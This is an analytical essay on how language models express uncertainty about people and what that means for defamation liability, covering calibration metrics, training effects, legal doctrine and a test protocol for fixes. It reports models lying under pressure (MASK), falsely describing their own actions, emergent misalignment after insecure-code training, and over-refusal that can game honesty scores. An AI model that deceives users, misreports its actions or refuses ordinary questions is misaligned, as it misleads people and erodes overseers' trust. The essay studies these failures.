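Turning words into probabilities is the hardest part. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do it: ask people what number a phrase suggests, learn the numbers from a small set of checked answers, or have another language model judge the phrase in context. The second method can make almost any model look calibrated, because it assigns "possibly" whatever number fits the checked answers. For defamation, the number should reflect how readers understand the phrase, since the damage depends on what they believe. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a similar definition, the probability a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the model's response.

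The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The score rewards both calibration and resolution (how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones).

Suppose two models each make 100 statements about people, and 70 of each model's statements are true. Model A assigns every statement a 70% probability of being true. Model B assigns 95% to 60 statements, of which 57 are true, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are true.

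| | Statements | Stated confidence | True | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21 |
| Model B, confident | 60 | 95% | 57 | 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² = 2.85 |
| Model B, doubtful | 40 | 32.5% | 13 | 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325² ≈ 8.78 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but model A scores 0.21 and model B about 0.116. Model B's 40 doubtful statements include 27 of its 30 false ones, so its readers know what to check, whereas model A's readers have to check everything or nothing.

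The score splits into parts that show where the difference comes from. If *s* is the share of statements that are true, then

Brier score = miscalibration + *s*(1 − *s*) − resolution

Miscalibration is zero for both models, and *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of true statements and the overall share. It is zero for A and 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.375², or about 0.094, for B. This difference accounts for the whole gap between the models.

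Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that a model has no calibration error if it gives every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, although that confidence is useless for spotting hallucinations. If a developer publishes only a calibration figure, its model could therefore be hedging uniformly.

Researchers often measure resolution as AUROC, the chance that a random true statement has higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Model A gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B gets about 0.86, which would be good for a real system. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published results for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the range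 was 0.68 to 0.72.

They also simulated a developer that relies on abstention. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. This loss is the best argument for well-placed doubt, because the system can instead keep those answers and mark them as uncertain.

A model can still get a decent resolution score with a crude rule. Yona and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that models may learn to hedge whenever a question concerns something rare. Statements about obscure people are wrong more often, so this rule would look like good judgment in a sample that mixes obscure and well-known people. A tester should also measure resolution among obscure people alone, where the rule would hedge equally for everyone.

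### Whether the words match the model's internal state

The Brier score compares a model's words with the facts, whereas honesty, as defined earlier, depends on whether those words match what the model internally represents. Researchers usually estimate the model's internal confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. If half of the new answers contradict the original, that confidence is about 50%, so stating the original answer without qualification overstates it.

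In a 2024 study, Yona and colleagues tested five Google and OpenAI models this way, with 20 extra answers to each question. On their scale, 1 means the wording always matches the internal confidence, and a model that never hedges gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, the best model reached 0.70, but its hedges were only weakly related to its internal confidence.

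Under this measure's formula, a model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, higher than any of the models tested. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it hedge uniformly, so a tester needs to check resolution on this measure too.

Newer models had not improved much by mid-2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used a refined version of the scale. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts from *MetaFaith* (2025) designed to make hedging more faithful. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then.

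Someone who had learned what a model means by "probably" in history questions could not rely on that meaning in a question about a neighbour's criminal record. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a particular phrase. The averages for different phrases were close together, and the same phrase could mean different things on different subjects. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly consistent order, but for several this was largely because answers without any hedge stayed at the top. When the researchers left those answers out, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

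These studies rely on uncertain estimates of models' internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimation methods to the same reasoning by the open model QwQ-32B on a set of expert questions. The estimated average confidence was 82%, 61% or 70%, depending on the method. So a developer's claim that its model "faithfully reports its uncertainty" means little unless the developer states how it measured that uncertainty.

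### How training spoils calibration, and how it can help

Before developers turn a language model into a chatbot, its confidence is often quite accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by lowering the 70%, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models of many sizes were well calibrated in short answers when they had only had this first round of training. Later training to follow instructions broke that calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering.

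The damage can be large, and it affects the people a model knows least about. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five open models before and after this later training. Wrong answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability became 10 to 35 times as common. Mistral-7B was right in about 96% of the answers it gave with such confidence before the training, and in about 75% afterwards. These errors were most frequent for fairly obscure subjects. Asking again often didn't expose them, because the models repeated the same invented answer each time in 68% of cases. A model that repeats such an error without hedging counts as honest by the repeated-question test, but a false accusation made this way does no less harm to the person accused.

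One cause is that developers reward confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that the reward models used in training, which stand in for human raters, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration also gets worse because developers generally don't measure it. Huang and colleagues found that prompts and other fixes applied after training could remove at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping nearly all the correct answers. Changing the training cut these errors by up to 35% in one model.

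Training can also reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer along with its confidence *q*. The reward was

1 − (*q* − 1)² for a correct answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, reaching *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

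They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with some of the necessary evidence removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The model had learned both to sound less sure and to separate good answers from bad ones, though it separated them much less well than the invented Model B. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method by also using the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

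The most relevant test for legal purposes is by Band and colleagues, because it involved biographies. They had the open model Llama 2 7B answer the same question many times, combined the answers into a summary that stated each claim with confidence reflecting how often it appeared, and trained the model on these summaries. Then they rewarded the model for text that let a reader make accurate forecasts. The training used only trivia questions, but when the model wrote biographies of 500 people, its claims were better calibrated and more accurate than those of a version trained only to be factual. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

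Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model's hedges to match how much its answers vary, without changing the answers themselves. Liu and colleagues got better results by also rewarding a model for judging how well its stated confidence matched its internal confidence. After training on 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 on their scale without losing accuracy. This small open model scores well above GPT-5 on the same measure, so a large developer can hardly argue that expressing doubt faithfully is technically infeasible.

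### What the law does with a hedged accusation

A model trained like this might write, "I estimate a 30% chance that he was convicted of fraud." If the estimate is calibrated, seven out of ten such accusations are false, and American law gives the developer little protection for disclosing the uncertainty.

Adding "reportedly" seldom prevents liability, because of the republication rule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* gives the example "Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery." The sentence is true if Teresa did allege it, but whoever repeats it may be liable if Paul is innocent. In a 1985 Rhode Island case, a newspaper reported a rumour that a property developer was behind a series of fires, but added that some residents were stretching the facts and that fire officials suspected local children. The court held that the report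 could still be defamatory.

Phrases such as "may have" and "I may be misremembering" fail for a similar reason, because they leave the accusation in place. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* that people act on rumours even though everyone knows they are unreliable. An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests he is right. When the researchers hedged exactly the contributions that an AI partner got wrong, people still accepted 34% of them, down from 59%. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty had no statistically significant effect.

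There are exceptions, but they fit chatbots badly:

- **Fair report** covers accurate accounts of court cases and other government proceedings. It could protect a summary of a real trial, but not of an invented one.
- **Neutral reportage** covers even-handed reports of serious charges that a responsible organization makes against a public figure. Most courts that have considered this privilege have rejected it.
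- **Private warnings** cover a rumour passed on as a rumour where the relationship makes that reasonable, as when a parent warns a daughter about her fiancé. A chatbot has no such relationship with its user, although someone checking a babysitter might have an equally good reason to ask.

A public figure can prove actual malice by showing that the speaker seriously doubted the statement was true, which creates a problem for calibrated models. If the system recorded 30% confidence in an accusation and displayed it anyway, a claimant could present the number as proof of serious doubt. A court might respond that a number inside a program isn't the state of mind of anyone at the company. But a cautious lawyer could still advise the developer not to measure doubt, which would harm accuracy.

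Specific doubt deserves better treatment than a standing notice, even if it shouldn't be a complete defence. A notice under every answer works like Model A's "70% likely", but a warning attached to one claim can change what readers believe about that claim, and so reduce the harm. In an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh briefly draws a similar distinction, writing that a newspaper can't escape liability by adding a warning to an accusation, "much less" by printing a general one on its front page. Courts could consider specific doubt when deciding what a statement meant, how much damage it did and whether the developer took reasonable care.

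Developers would need to show that the doubt was real, or they would just put "may have" in front of every accusation. Resolution figures for statements about people, which measure how well a model's confidence separates true claims from false ones, would supply that evidence. The wording also matters because it can show readers where the doubt comes from. For Ashley MacIsaac, "I found a report about a convicted man with this surname, but nothing that shows he is the musician" would have been far more accurate than "he may have a conviction". When the evidence is very weak, the model should leave the accusation out, because even a calibrated "5% chance that he is a sex offender" could lead to an innocent man losing his job.

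### When hedging everything is cheapest

Uniform hedging makes sense for a developer if it lowers legal costs a little and users barely notice it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a correct answer earns $0.01 and a false accusation costs $0.50 on average, and that a warning cuts the legal cost by a fifth. If one answer in 1,000 contains a false accusation, the warning saves $0.0001 per answer. That is 1% of what a correct answer earns, so the warning is worth adding only if it reduces revenue by less than 1%. For questions about criminal records, where perhaps one answer in 100 contains a false accusation, the warning saves ten times as much. The developer would put a discreet notice under every answer and hedge more heavily on anything about crime, without finding out which accusations are doubtful.

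Selective doubt annoys users less than uniform hedging because it appears less often, but the developer has to pay for the training. If courts gave both the same credit, the law would give developers no additional reason to do that training.

Users seem to dislike repeated caveats. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model after complaints that earlier versions were stiff and overbearing. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI promised fewer disclaimers and unnecessary refusals, but also more accurate answers and less "overly declarative phrasing". Warnings have become rarer even in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' outputs in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025.

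Even useful doubt can make a chatbot harder to sell. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people's own answers more accurate but left them less willing to act on what the system told them. Still, people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) agreed that they wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and one suggested highlighting the less certain parts of an answer. But one participant took "high confidence" to mean the system had already checked the facts, so a confidence label can also mislead.

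Annoyance can therefore push a developer towards better-placed hedges, or towards confident text with a small notice underneath. Comparing the model's Brier scores before and after the change shows which one the developer made. Dropping hedges from true statements improves the score. But if Model B stated all 100 of its claims with 95% confidence, its score would worsen from 0.116 to about 0.27, and its readers would be worse off than Model A's.

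## Testing whether a fix reaches beyond the case that prompted it

When a developer retrains its model after a complaint, the training may remove only that falsehood, or it may make the model more truthful about everyone. No published study seems to have taken a model that a developer retrained because of a defamation claim and tested it on questions about people who never complained. Any answer has to be inferred from experiments on similar kinds of training, most of which used small open models that are now well behind the best.

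### What a fix can teach

An output filter or a name block doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the model learns nothing that could carry over to other cases. A hidden instruction doesn't change the weights either, but one that applies to everyone, such as "report a conviction only if a source confirms it", may protect people beyond the original case for as long as it stays in place.

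Retraining does change the weights, but the same examples can teach several different rules. Suppose OpenAI had responded to Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, by training ChatGPT to answer 500 questions about his past (an invented number) with "I have no record of a conviction". ChatGPT could have learned to give that answer only about Hood, about all politicians, about everybody, or only about people for whom it has no such record. All four rules fit the examples. A model that gave the answer about everybody would give it about convicted criminals too. To teach the model to rely on what it knows, OpenAI would have had to add questions about people with well-documented convictions, where the right answer states the conviction, and about people so obscure that the model can't answer even harmless questions about them.

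Refusal training is ambiguous in the same way. If every question a model is trained to refuse names a person and mentions a crime, the model may learn to refuse questions about people, questions about crime, or only questions that combine the two.

Training a model on the true facts about a complainant can make it less factual. In *FLAME* (2024), a model wrote more accurate biographies when given retrieved documents than when writing from memory, but training it on these better biographies made it less factual. A likely reason is that the biographies contained details the model had never learned, so the training taught it to state such details whether or not it had learned them. One corrected biography would hardly have this effect, but responding to thousands of complaints this way might make a model guess more.

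### Factuality training tested on other subjects

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of several hundred well-known people. Software split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Whenever two biographies of the same person differed in accuracy, the researchers marked the more accurate one as preferred and trained the model to favour answers like it.

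For the version they published in 2024, they trained one copy of Llama-2-Chat on biographies and another on questions about medical conditions, then tested each copy on both subjects.

| Llama-2-Chat | Biographies: true and false statements per answer | Accuracy | Medical questions: true and false statements per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 and 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 and 6.7 | 61.9% |
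| Trained on the same subject | 20.0 and 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 and 6.2 | 66.7% |
| Trained on the other subject | 21.1 and 5.5 | 79.6% | 11.6 and 6.7 | 63.5% |

Training on medical questions raised accuracy on biographies by 2.2 percentage points, a little under half the gain from training on biographies. Training on biographies raised accuracy on medical questions by about a third as much as training on medical questions did. But the model trained on biographies still made 6.7 false statements per medical answer, as many as before, and its accuracy rose only because it added true ones. The added true statements help readers but don't help anyone defamed by a false one.

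Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, found less generalisation. They trained two Llama models on biographies of famous people, using five training methods, and then tested them on other tasks. With the method that Tian and colleagues had used, Llama-3-8B improved from 86.4% to 91.9% on biographies and from 69.1% to 72.3% on open-ended explanations. On short factual questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child, it fell from 74.3% to 70.2%. All five methods lowered this score in both models. So the gains from training on long texts about people did not carry over to short questions, even though some of those questions were about people.

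They also tried questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he won the 1921 prize. Such questions matter for defamation because a user who has heard a rumour may ask "When did he get out of prison?" about someone who was never in prison. The same training lowered Llama-3-8B's score on false-premise questions from 82.9% to 56.0% but raised the older Llama-2-7B's from 23.0% to 36.2%. A developer evidently can't predict whether the training will help or hurt without testing its own model.

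To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues compared each model's word choices before and after training. The choices changed about three times as often in biographies as in other answers, so the main problem seemed to be that the models had learned little that applied elsewhere. Adding more biographies didn't help, and the short answers got worse. Adding single facts on which a model contradicted itself when asked repeatedly gave better results, but with the same training method, Llama-3-8B still reached only 67.3% on the false-premise questions, well below its original score.

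The most encouraging results are in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). The researchers had a model write ten passages about each subject and split them into claims. They deleted the claims that the model seemed to represent as false, using a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state. They then trained the model on what remained. If nothing remained, they used a short apology as the training answer, for example for not knowing much about the subject.

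After this training on biographies, the open model Mistral-7B wrote more accurate plot summaries of books and films, with the share of correct claims rising from 13.6% to 59.7%. Its summaries still contained about ten claims each, and it declined only 2.5% of requests, so it had not improved by saying less. The same procedure raised Llama-2's accuracy on plots only from 47.4% to 53.2%, and that model's summaries became shorter.

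On medical terms, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 53.6%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 66 to 24. That works out to a drop from about 43 false claims per answer to 11, and from about 23 true ones to 13. When the researchers trained Mistral on plots instead, it declined to write 44.5% of the biographies, up from 1.2%. Somebody who counted only false statements about people would consider that training a great success, even though Mistral had declined to write about almost half of them.

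As a control, the researchers deleted claims at random instead of using the probe, and Mistral's accuracy on biographies still rose from 29.6% to 53.4%. With the probe it reached 76.6%. So about half of the gain required no information about which claims were true, probably because shorter training answers trained the model to write less and leave out the details it was most likely to get wrong. Training on Wikipedia text, which is more accurate than anything the model wrote, raised accuracy to only 54.9%. Like the *FLAME* result, this suggests that developers should train a model on facts it has already learned rather than on new ones.

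### Learning to admit ignorance

Abstention might generalise more easily than accuracy, because a model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning new facts. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first asked a model all the questions in its training set. They added "I am sure" to the training answer where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. They trained models on some subjects and tested them on others.

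Their score is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. With the method, the largest model, LLaMA-13B, scored 77.3 and 77.4 on unfamiliar subjects in two sets of questions, compared with 64.1 and 67.4 after ordinary training. With the two smaller models, the method beat ordinary training in only two of four comparisons. The method therefore seemed to need a fairly capable model, though a model considered large in 2023 is tiny by current standards.

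A second result is weaker evidence that the models had learned to be selective than the comparison of their confidence in right and wrong answers. After the training, the models refused between 87% and 99% of questions that rested on false premises or made-up concepts, while models with ordinary training refused between 1% and 35%. But refusing was correct for every one of these questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

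Later work supports the idea that doubt can generalise. When Band and colleagues trained a model on trivia, the calibration of its biographies also improved. But systems that search the web can also attach information to the wrong person. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts *R-Tuning* to systems that use retrieved documents, teaching them to decline when they don't know the answer even with those documents. The summary about Ashley MacIsaac had plenty of information but no reason to connect it to him. A system trained to abstain only when its search finds too little could still make that mistake with full confidence, so the training would also need examples in which the documents concern somebody else with the same surname.

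### Internal signals for familiar names

Models seem to contain a general signal for whether they recognise a name, which is one reason to expect abstention to generalise. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many simpler components, with only a few active at a time.

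The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, in all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated a component for known names, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names.

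The researchers then strengthened each of these components. Strengthening the one for unknown names made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about names it didn't know, but it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the one for known names, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

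The researchers found these components in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, but the components also controlled refusals in the chatbot. The later training had apparently connected "I don't know" to a signal that already existed. If other models work this way, training a model to admit ignorance about a few hundred people might improve its answers about millions of others, because the signal doesn't depend on which people were included in the training.

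Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name switches the refusal off. A review of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. The model then invents an answer. Anthropic's researchers hypothesise that many hallucinations may start this way.

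Such a signal is weak protection against defamation because it responds to names, while a defamation claim depends on a particular fact about the person. The people most at risk may be moderately well known, such as law professors, local politicians and radio hosts. Their names appear in training data often enough for the model to answer, but it may have learned nothing about their legal history. Jonathan Turley and Mark Walters fit this description, although nobody has examined whether a misfiring signal caused the false statements about them. A private person who shares a celebrity's name could have the same problem. Training that strengthens the link between unknown names and "I don't know" would do little for any of these people, because the model also needs to detect whether it has learned the relevant fact.

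### More accurate, but no more honest

A model that becomes more accurate about everyone may not become more honest. It can learn more facts and still contradict them when a prompt gives it a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The tester first gives the model a prompt that encourages a false statement, for instance as part of a press statement, then asks about the same fact in several neutral questions. Consistent answers to the neutral questions count as the model's belief. The model lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief contradicts the truth.

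Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples. Newer models may do better or worse, but the relationship between accuracy and honesty is more important than the exact rates. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on how much it has learned. Some simple methods, such as adjusting the model's internal state while it generates an answer, improved honesty.

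Suppose a round of training raises the accuracy of a model's neutral answers about people from 70% to 90%. Both before and after training, the model contradicts its own neutral answer in 30% of cases when a user asks for a damaging exposé. The model has become more accurate but no more honest. The developer could miss this because it would see fewer complaints from people whom ordinary users ask about, even though the model would still produce accusations when users asked for them.

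Users do apply this kind of pressure. Bard produced allegations against Peter Henderson when prompted to be a great private investigator, and Riehl got the false summary about Walters only after he kept asking. One of the six types of pressure in MASK tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already generated, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). A user who sees an accusation and asks the chatbot whether it is sure creates much the same situation.

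A cautious developer could exploit two limitations of MASK. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect honesty score. The test also doesn't check for omissions, so a model that described a teacher's awards but left out his conviction would pass.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models' answers to questions unrelated to programming then sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples mentioned no such ideas.

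The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that training a model to be honest about one complainant would make it honest about everyone, partly because of the result in one control condition. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, models trained on the same code did not become malicious. What spread from the examples seems to have depended on the reason they implied for the behaviour. Secretly harming a user implies something about the model's attitude to people in general. Examples in which a model declines to accuse Brian Hood could teach it not to state what it doesn't know, but they could equally teach it that Hood is a legal risk.

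A few honest examples also give a model less to learn, because most chatbots already answer most questions honestly, whereas secretly harmful code departs sharply from their usual behaviour. In Yuan and colleagues' study, which is more directly relevant than the code experiment, training on biographies left most other behaviour unchanged.

A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to deny a criminal conviction that the model has on record. That would train the model to deceive users about one narrow subject. Nobody has tested whether the deception would spread to other subjects, but the result with insecure code is a reason to check before releasing such a model.

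### A test protocol

A tester can find out how far a fix reaches by asking six groups of questions before and after it:

1. **The same claim, reworded.** Put the question in another language, in a role-play, without the person's name, and with a false premise such as "When was he released?"
2. **Other claims about the complainant.** Ask about true facts, both flattering and unflattering, and about accusations that the system has not made before. Keene and Starbuck both allege that new falsehoods followed the ones they had complained about.
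3. **People who never complained.** Choose them at random from different levels of fame, and include people with real convictions and people who share a surname with a convicted criminal.
4. **Companies.** Ask whether a firm has faced a fraud case or a regulator's warning.
5. **Facts about nobody in particular.** Film plots and medical terms would allow a comparison with the earlier experiments.
6. **The model's own actions.** Ask whether it opened a link, where it found a quotation, or why it declined to answer.

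For the last group, the tester has to know what the system really did. The developer's logs would show this, but an outsider can also give the model a link to a page that doesn't exist and see whether it describes the contents. Models often fail such tests. Anthropic's researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku claiming to have used a calculator when it had none, and ChatGPT gave a false account of its own name block. If a developer has taught its model to be honest in general, and not just careful about people, the model's reports about its own actions should improve too.

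The tester should then sort the answers into correct ones, falsehoods, "I don't know" and refusals, because each kind of fix shifts these counts differently. As an invented example, suppose a model is asked one question about each of 400 strangers and gives 300 correct answers, 40 false accusations and 60 answers of "I don't know". If the fix changes these figures to 298, 39 and 63, it was a patch. If they become 110 correct answers, 4 false accusations and 286 refusals, the model has learned to refuse questions about people. If they become 305, 10 and 85, with the new abstentions mainly on questions it used to get wrong, the fix has brought a real improvement for people who never complained.

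Even if a model makes no false accusations in *n* answers about different people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A tester therefore needs about 300 answers without a false accusation to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. To detect a fall from 10% to 5% reliably, the tester needs to ask about more than 400 people before the fix and another 400 after it. Asking about the same person ten times shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't replace asking about ten people.

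The developer shouldn't see the list of names in advance, because it could then fix only its answers about those names. The MASK benchmark keeps 500 of its examples private for a similar reason. A comparable system that faced no complaint should also answer the same questions.

The table shows the pattern each kind of fix should produce. These predictions are based partly on the experiments above and partly on how each fix works.

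| Fix | Same claim, reworded | Other claims about the complainant | People who never complained | Companies and other facts | Reports about its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Returns when the name is absent | True and false answers both stop | No change, except for namesakes | No change | No change; may misdescribe the block |
| Filter for one claim | Returns in a paraphrase | No change | No change | No change | No change |
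| Refusal training | Mostly refused; role-play may get through | More refusals, even on true facts | More refusals if the model learned to avoid people or crime | Little change | Little change |
| Training on the corrected facts | Usually correct | Little change | Little change, or more guessing | Little change, or more guessing | No change |
| Checking text against sources | Stops if the sources contradict it | Fewer unsupported claims | Fewer unsupported claims; mistaken identity remains | Fewer unsupported claims | Little change |
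| Training on the limits of its knowledge | Correct, or "I don't know" | Known facts remain; guesses turn into "I don't know" | As for the complainant, but weaker for half-familiar names | Some improvement | Uncertain |
| Honesty training | Same answer with or without pressure | Sincere errors remain | Sincere errors remain | Sincere errors remain | More accurate |

A real system will seldom match one row exactly, because developers combine fixes. For example, if a developer retrains a model and also blocks the complainant's name, the block would hide any improvement in answers about the complainant. Answers about other people would still show whether the model had improved, so a tester with little time should start with those.

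Anyone could already use most of these questions to compare an old copy of Google's Gemma with its successor. The answers would show whether the newer model makes fewer false accusations against people who never complained, but not whether Senator Blackburn's letter caused any improvement, because Google had several months to improve the model in other ways.

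## Who gets corrected, and who does not

A patch helps only the person who complained, so patches do more good when the people who complain are the ones models misdescribe most often. The best-known claimants include a mayor, a radio host, a filmmaker and an author. Most recent tests suggest that models make more mistakes about less prominent subjects, and private people also find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

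### Accuracy and prominence

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and dates of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The researchers used citation counts as a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training data. The error rate, which counted both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. Most papers are obscure, since the median among the 1.92 million they sampled from was seven citations. The prompt asked only for names, which gave the models little room to admit ignorance. At least one of the models, GPT-4o, is also now old.

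Other tests found smaller gaps. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones, though the subjects were not specifically people. The questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) were about people, with two scientists as the possible answers. One GPT model hallucinated in 10.87% of cases when neither scientist was very famous, and in 5.11% when at least one was in the top 1% by fame.

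Models are usually more accurate about popular subjects than obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 48% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about the most popular subjects were correct, compared with 37% for the least popular. GPT-5.4 was an exception, with 62% correct for the most popular subjects and 69% for the least popular. It also covered less of the available information about the obscure subjects, so it may have avoided errors by saying less. But all these subjects had entries in Wikidata, a public database, and most private people don't.

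Errors about people with almost no public record are hard even to count. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a sample the researchers checked, 68.4% of claims about subjects with a Wikipedia page were true and 1.2% were false. For subjects without a page, 57.6% were true, 0.6% were false, and the researchers could not verify the remaining 41.8%. They attribute the drop in true claims to missing evidence, not hallucination. That explanation is too generous for accusations, because if a model falsely reports that a private citizen went to prison, there is probably no web page stating that he didn't, and a checker would label the claim unverifiable.

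Developers have tested their models' accuracy about people mainly on those with a public record. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had never assessed how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. Without web search, later models got between 15.5% and 70% right on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. On short biographies of notable people, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it.

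OpenAI also told the regulators that ChatGPT is unlikely to produce personal information about private individuals, because they rarely appear in its training data. If so, ChatGPT gives few answers about private people, but a large share of those answers are wrong. A single wrong answer can still do serious damage if an employer or a landlord reads it.

### From discovery to a fix

People usually find out about a newspaper libel because many others have read it, whereas a chatbot's accusation may appear on only one screen. Ashley MacIsaac learned of the accusation against him because a concert was cancelled. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, discovered only by asking ChatGPT about himself that it called him a murderer, according to the complaint the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him. Someone who loses a job offer after a manager consults a chatbot may never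 learn why.

The next step is to document the statement. OpenAI asks for details such as a link to the chat, which a person who heard about the accusation second-hand won't have. Asking the same question again may produce a different answer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes an article on a clickbait website that placed Reuben Binns at the wrong university and quoted him saying something he could not remember. Binns and Edwards assume that ChatGPT wrote the quotation but have no proof.

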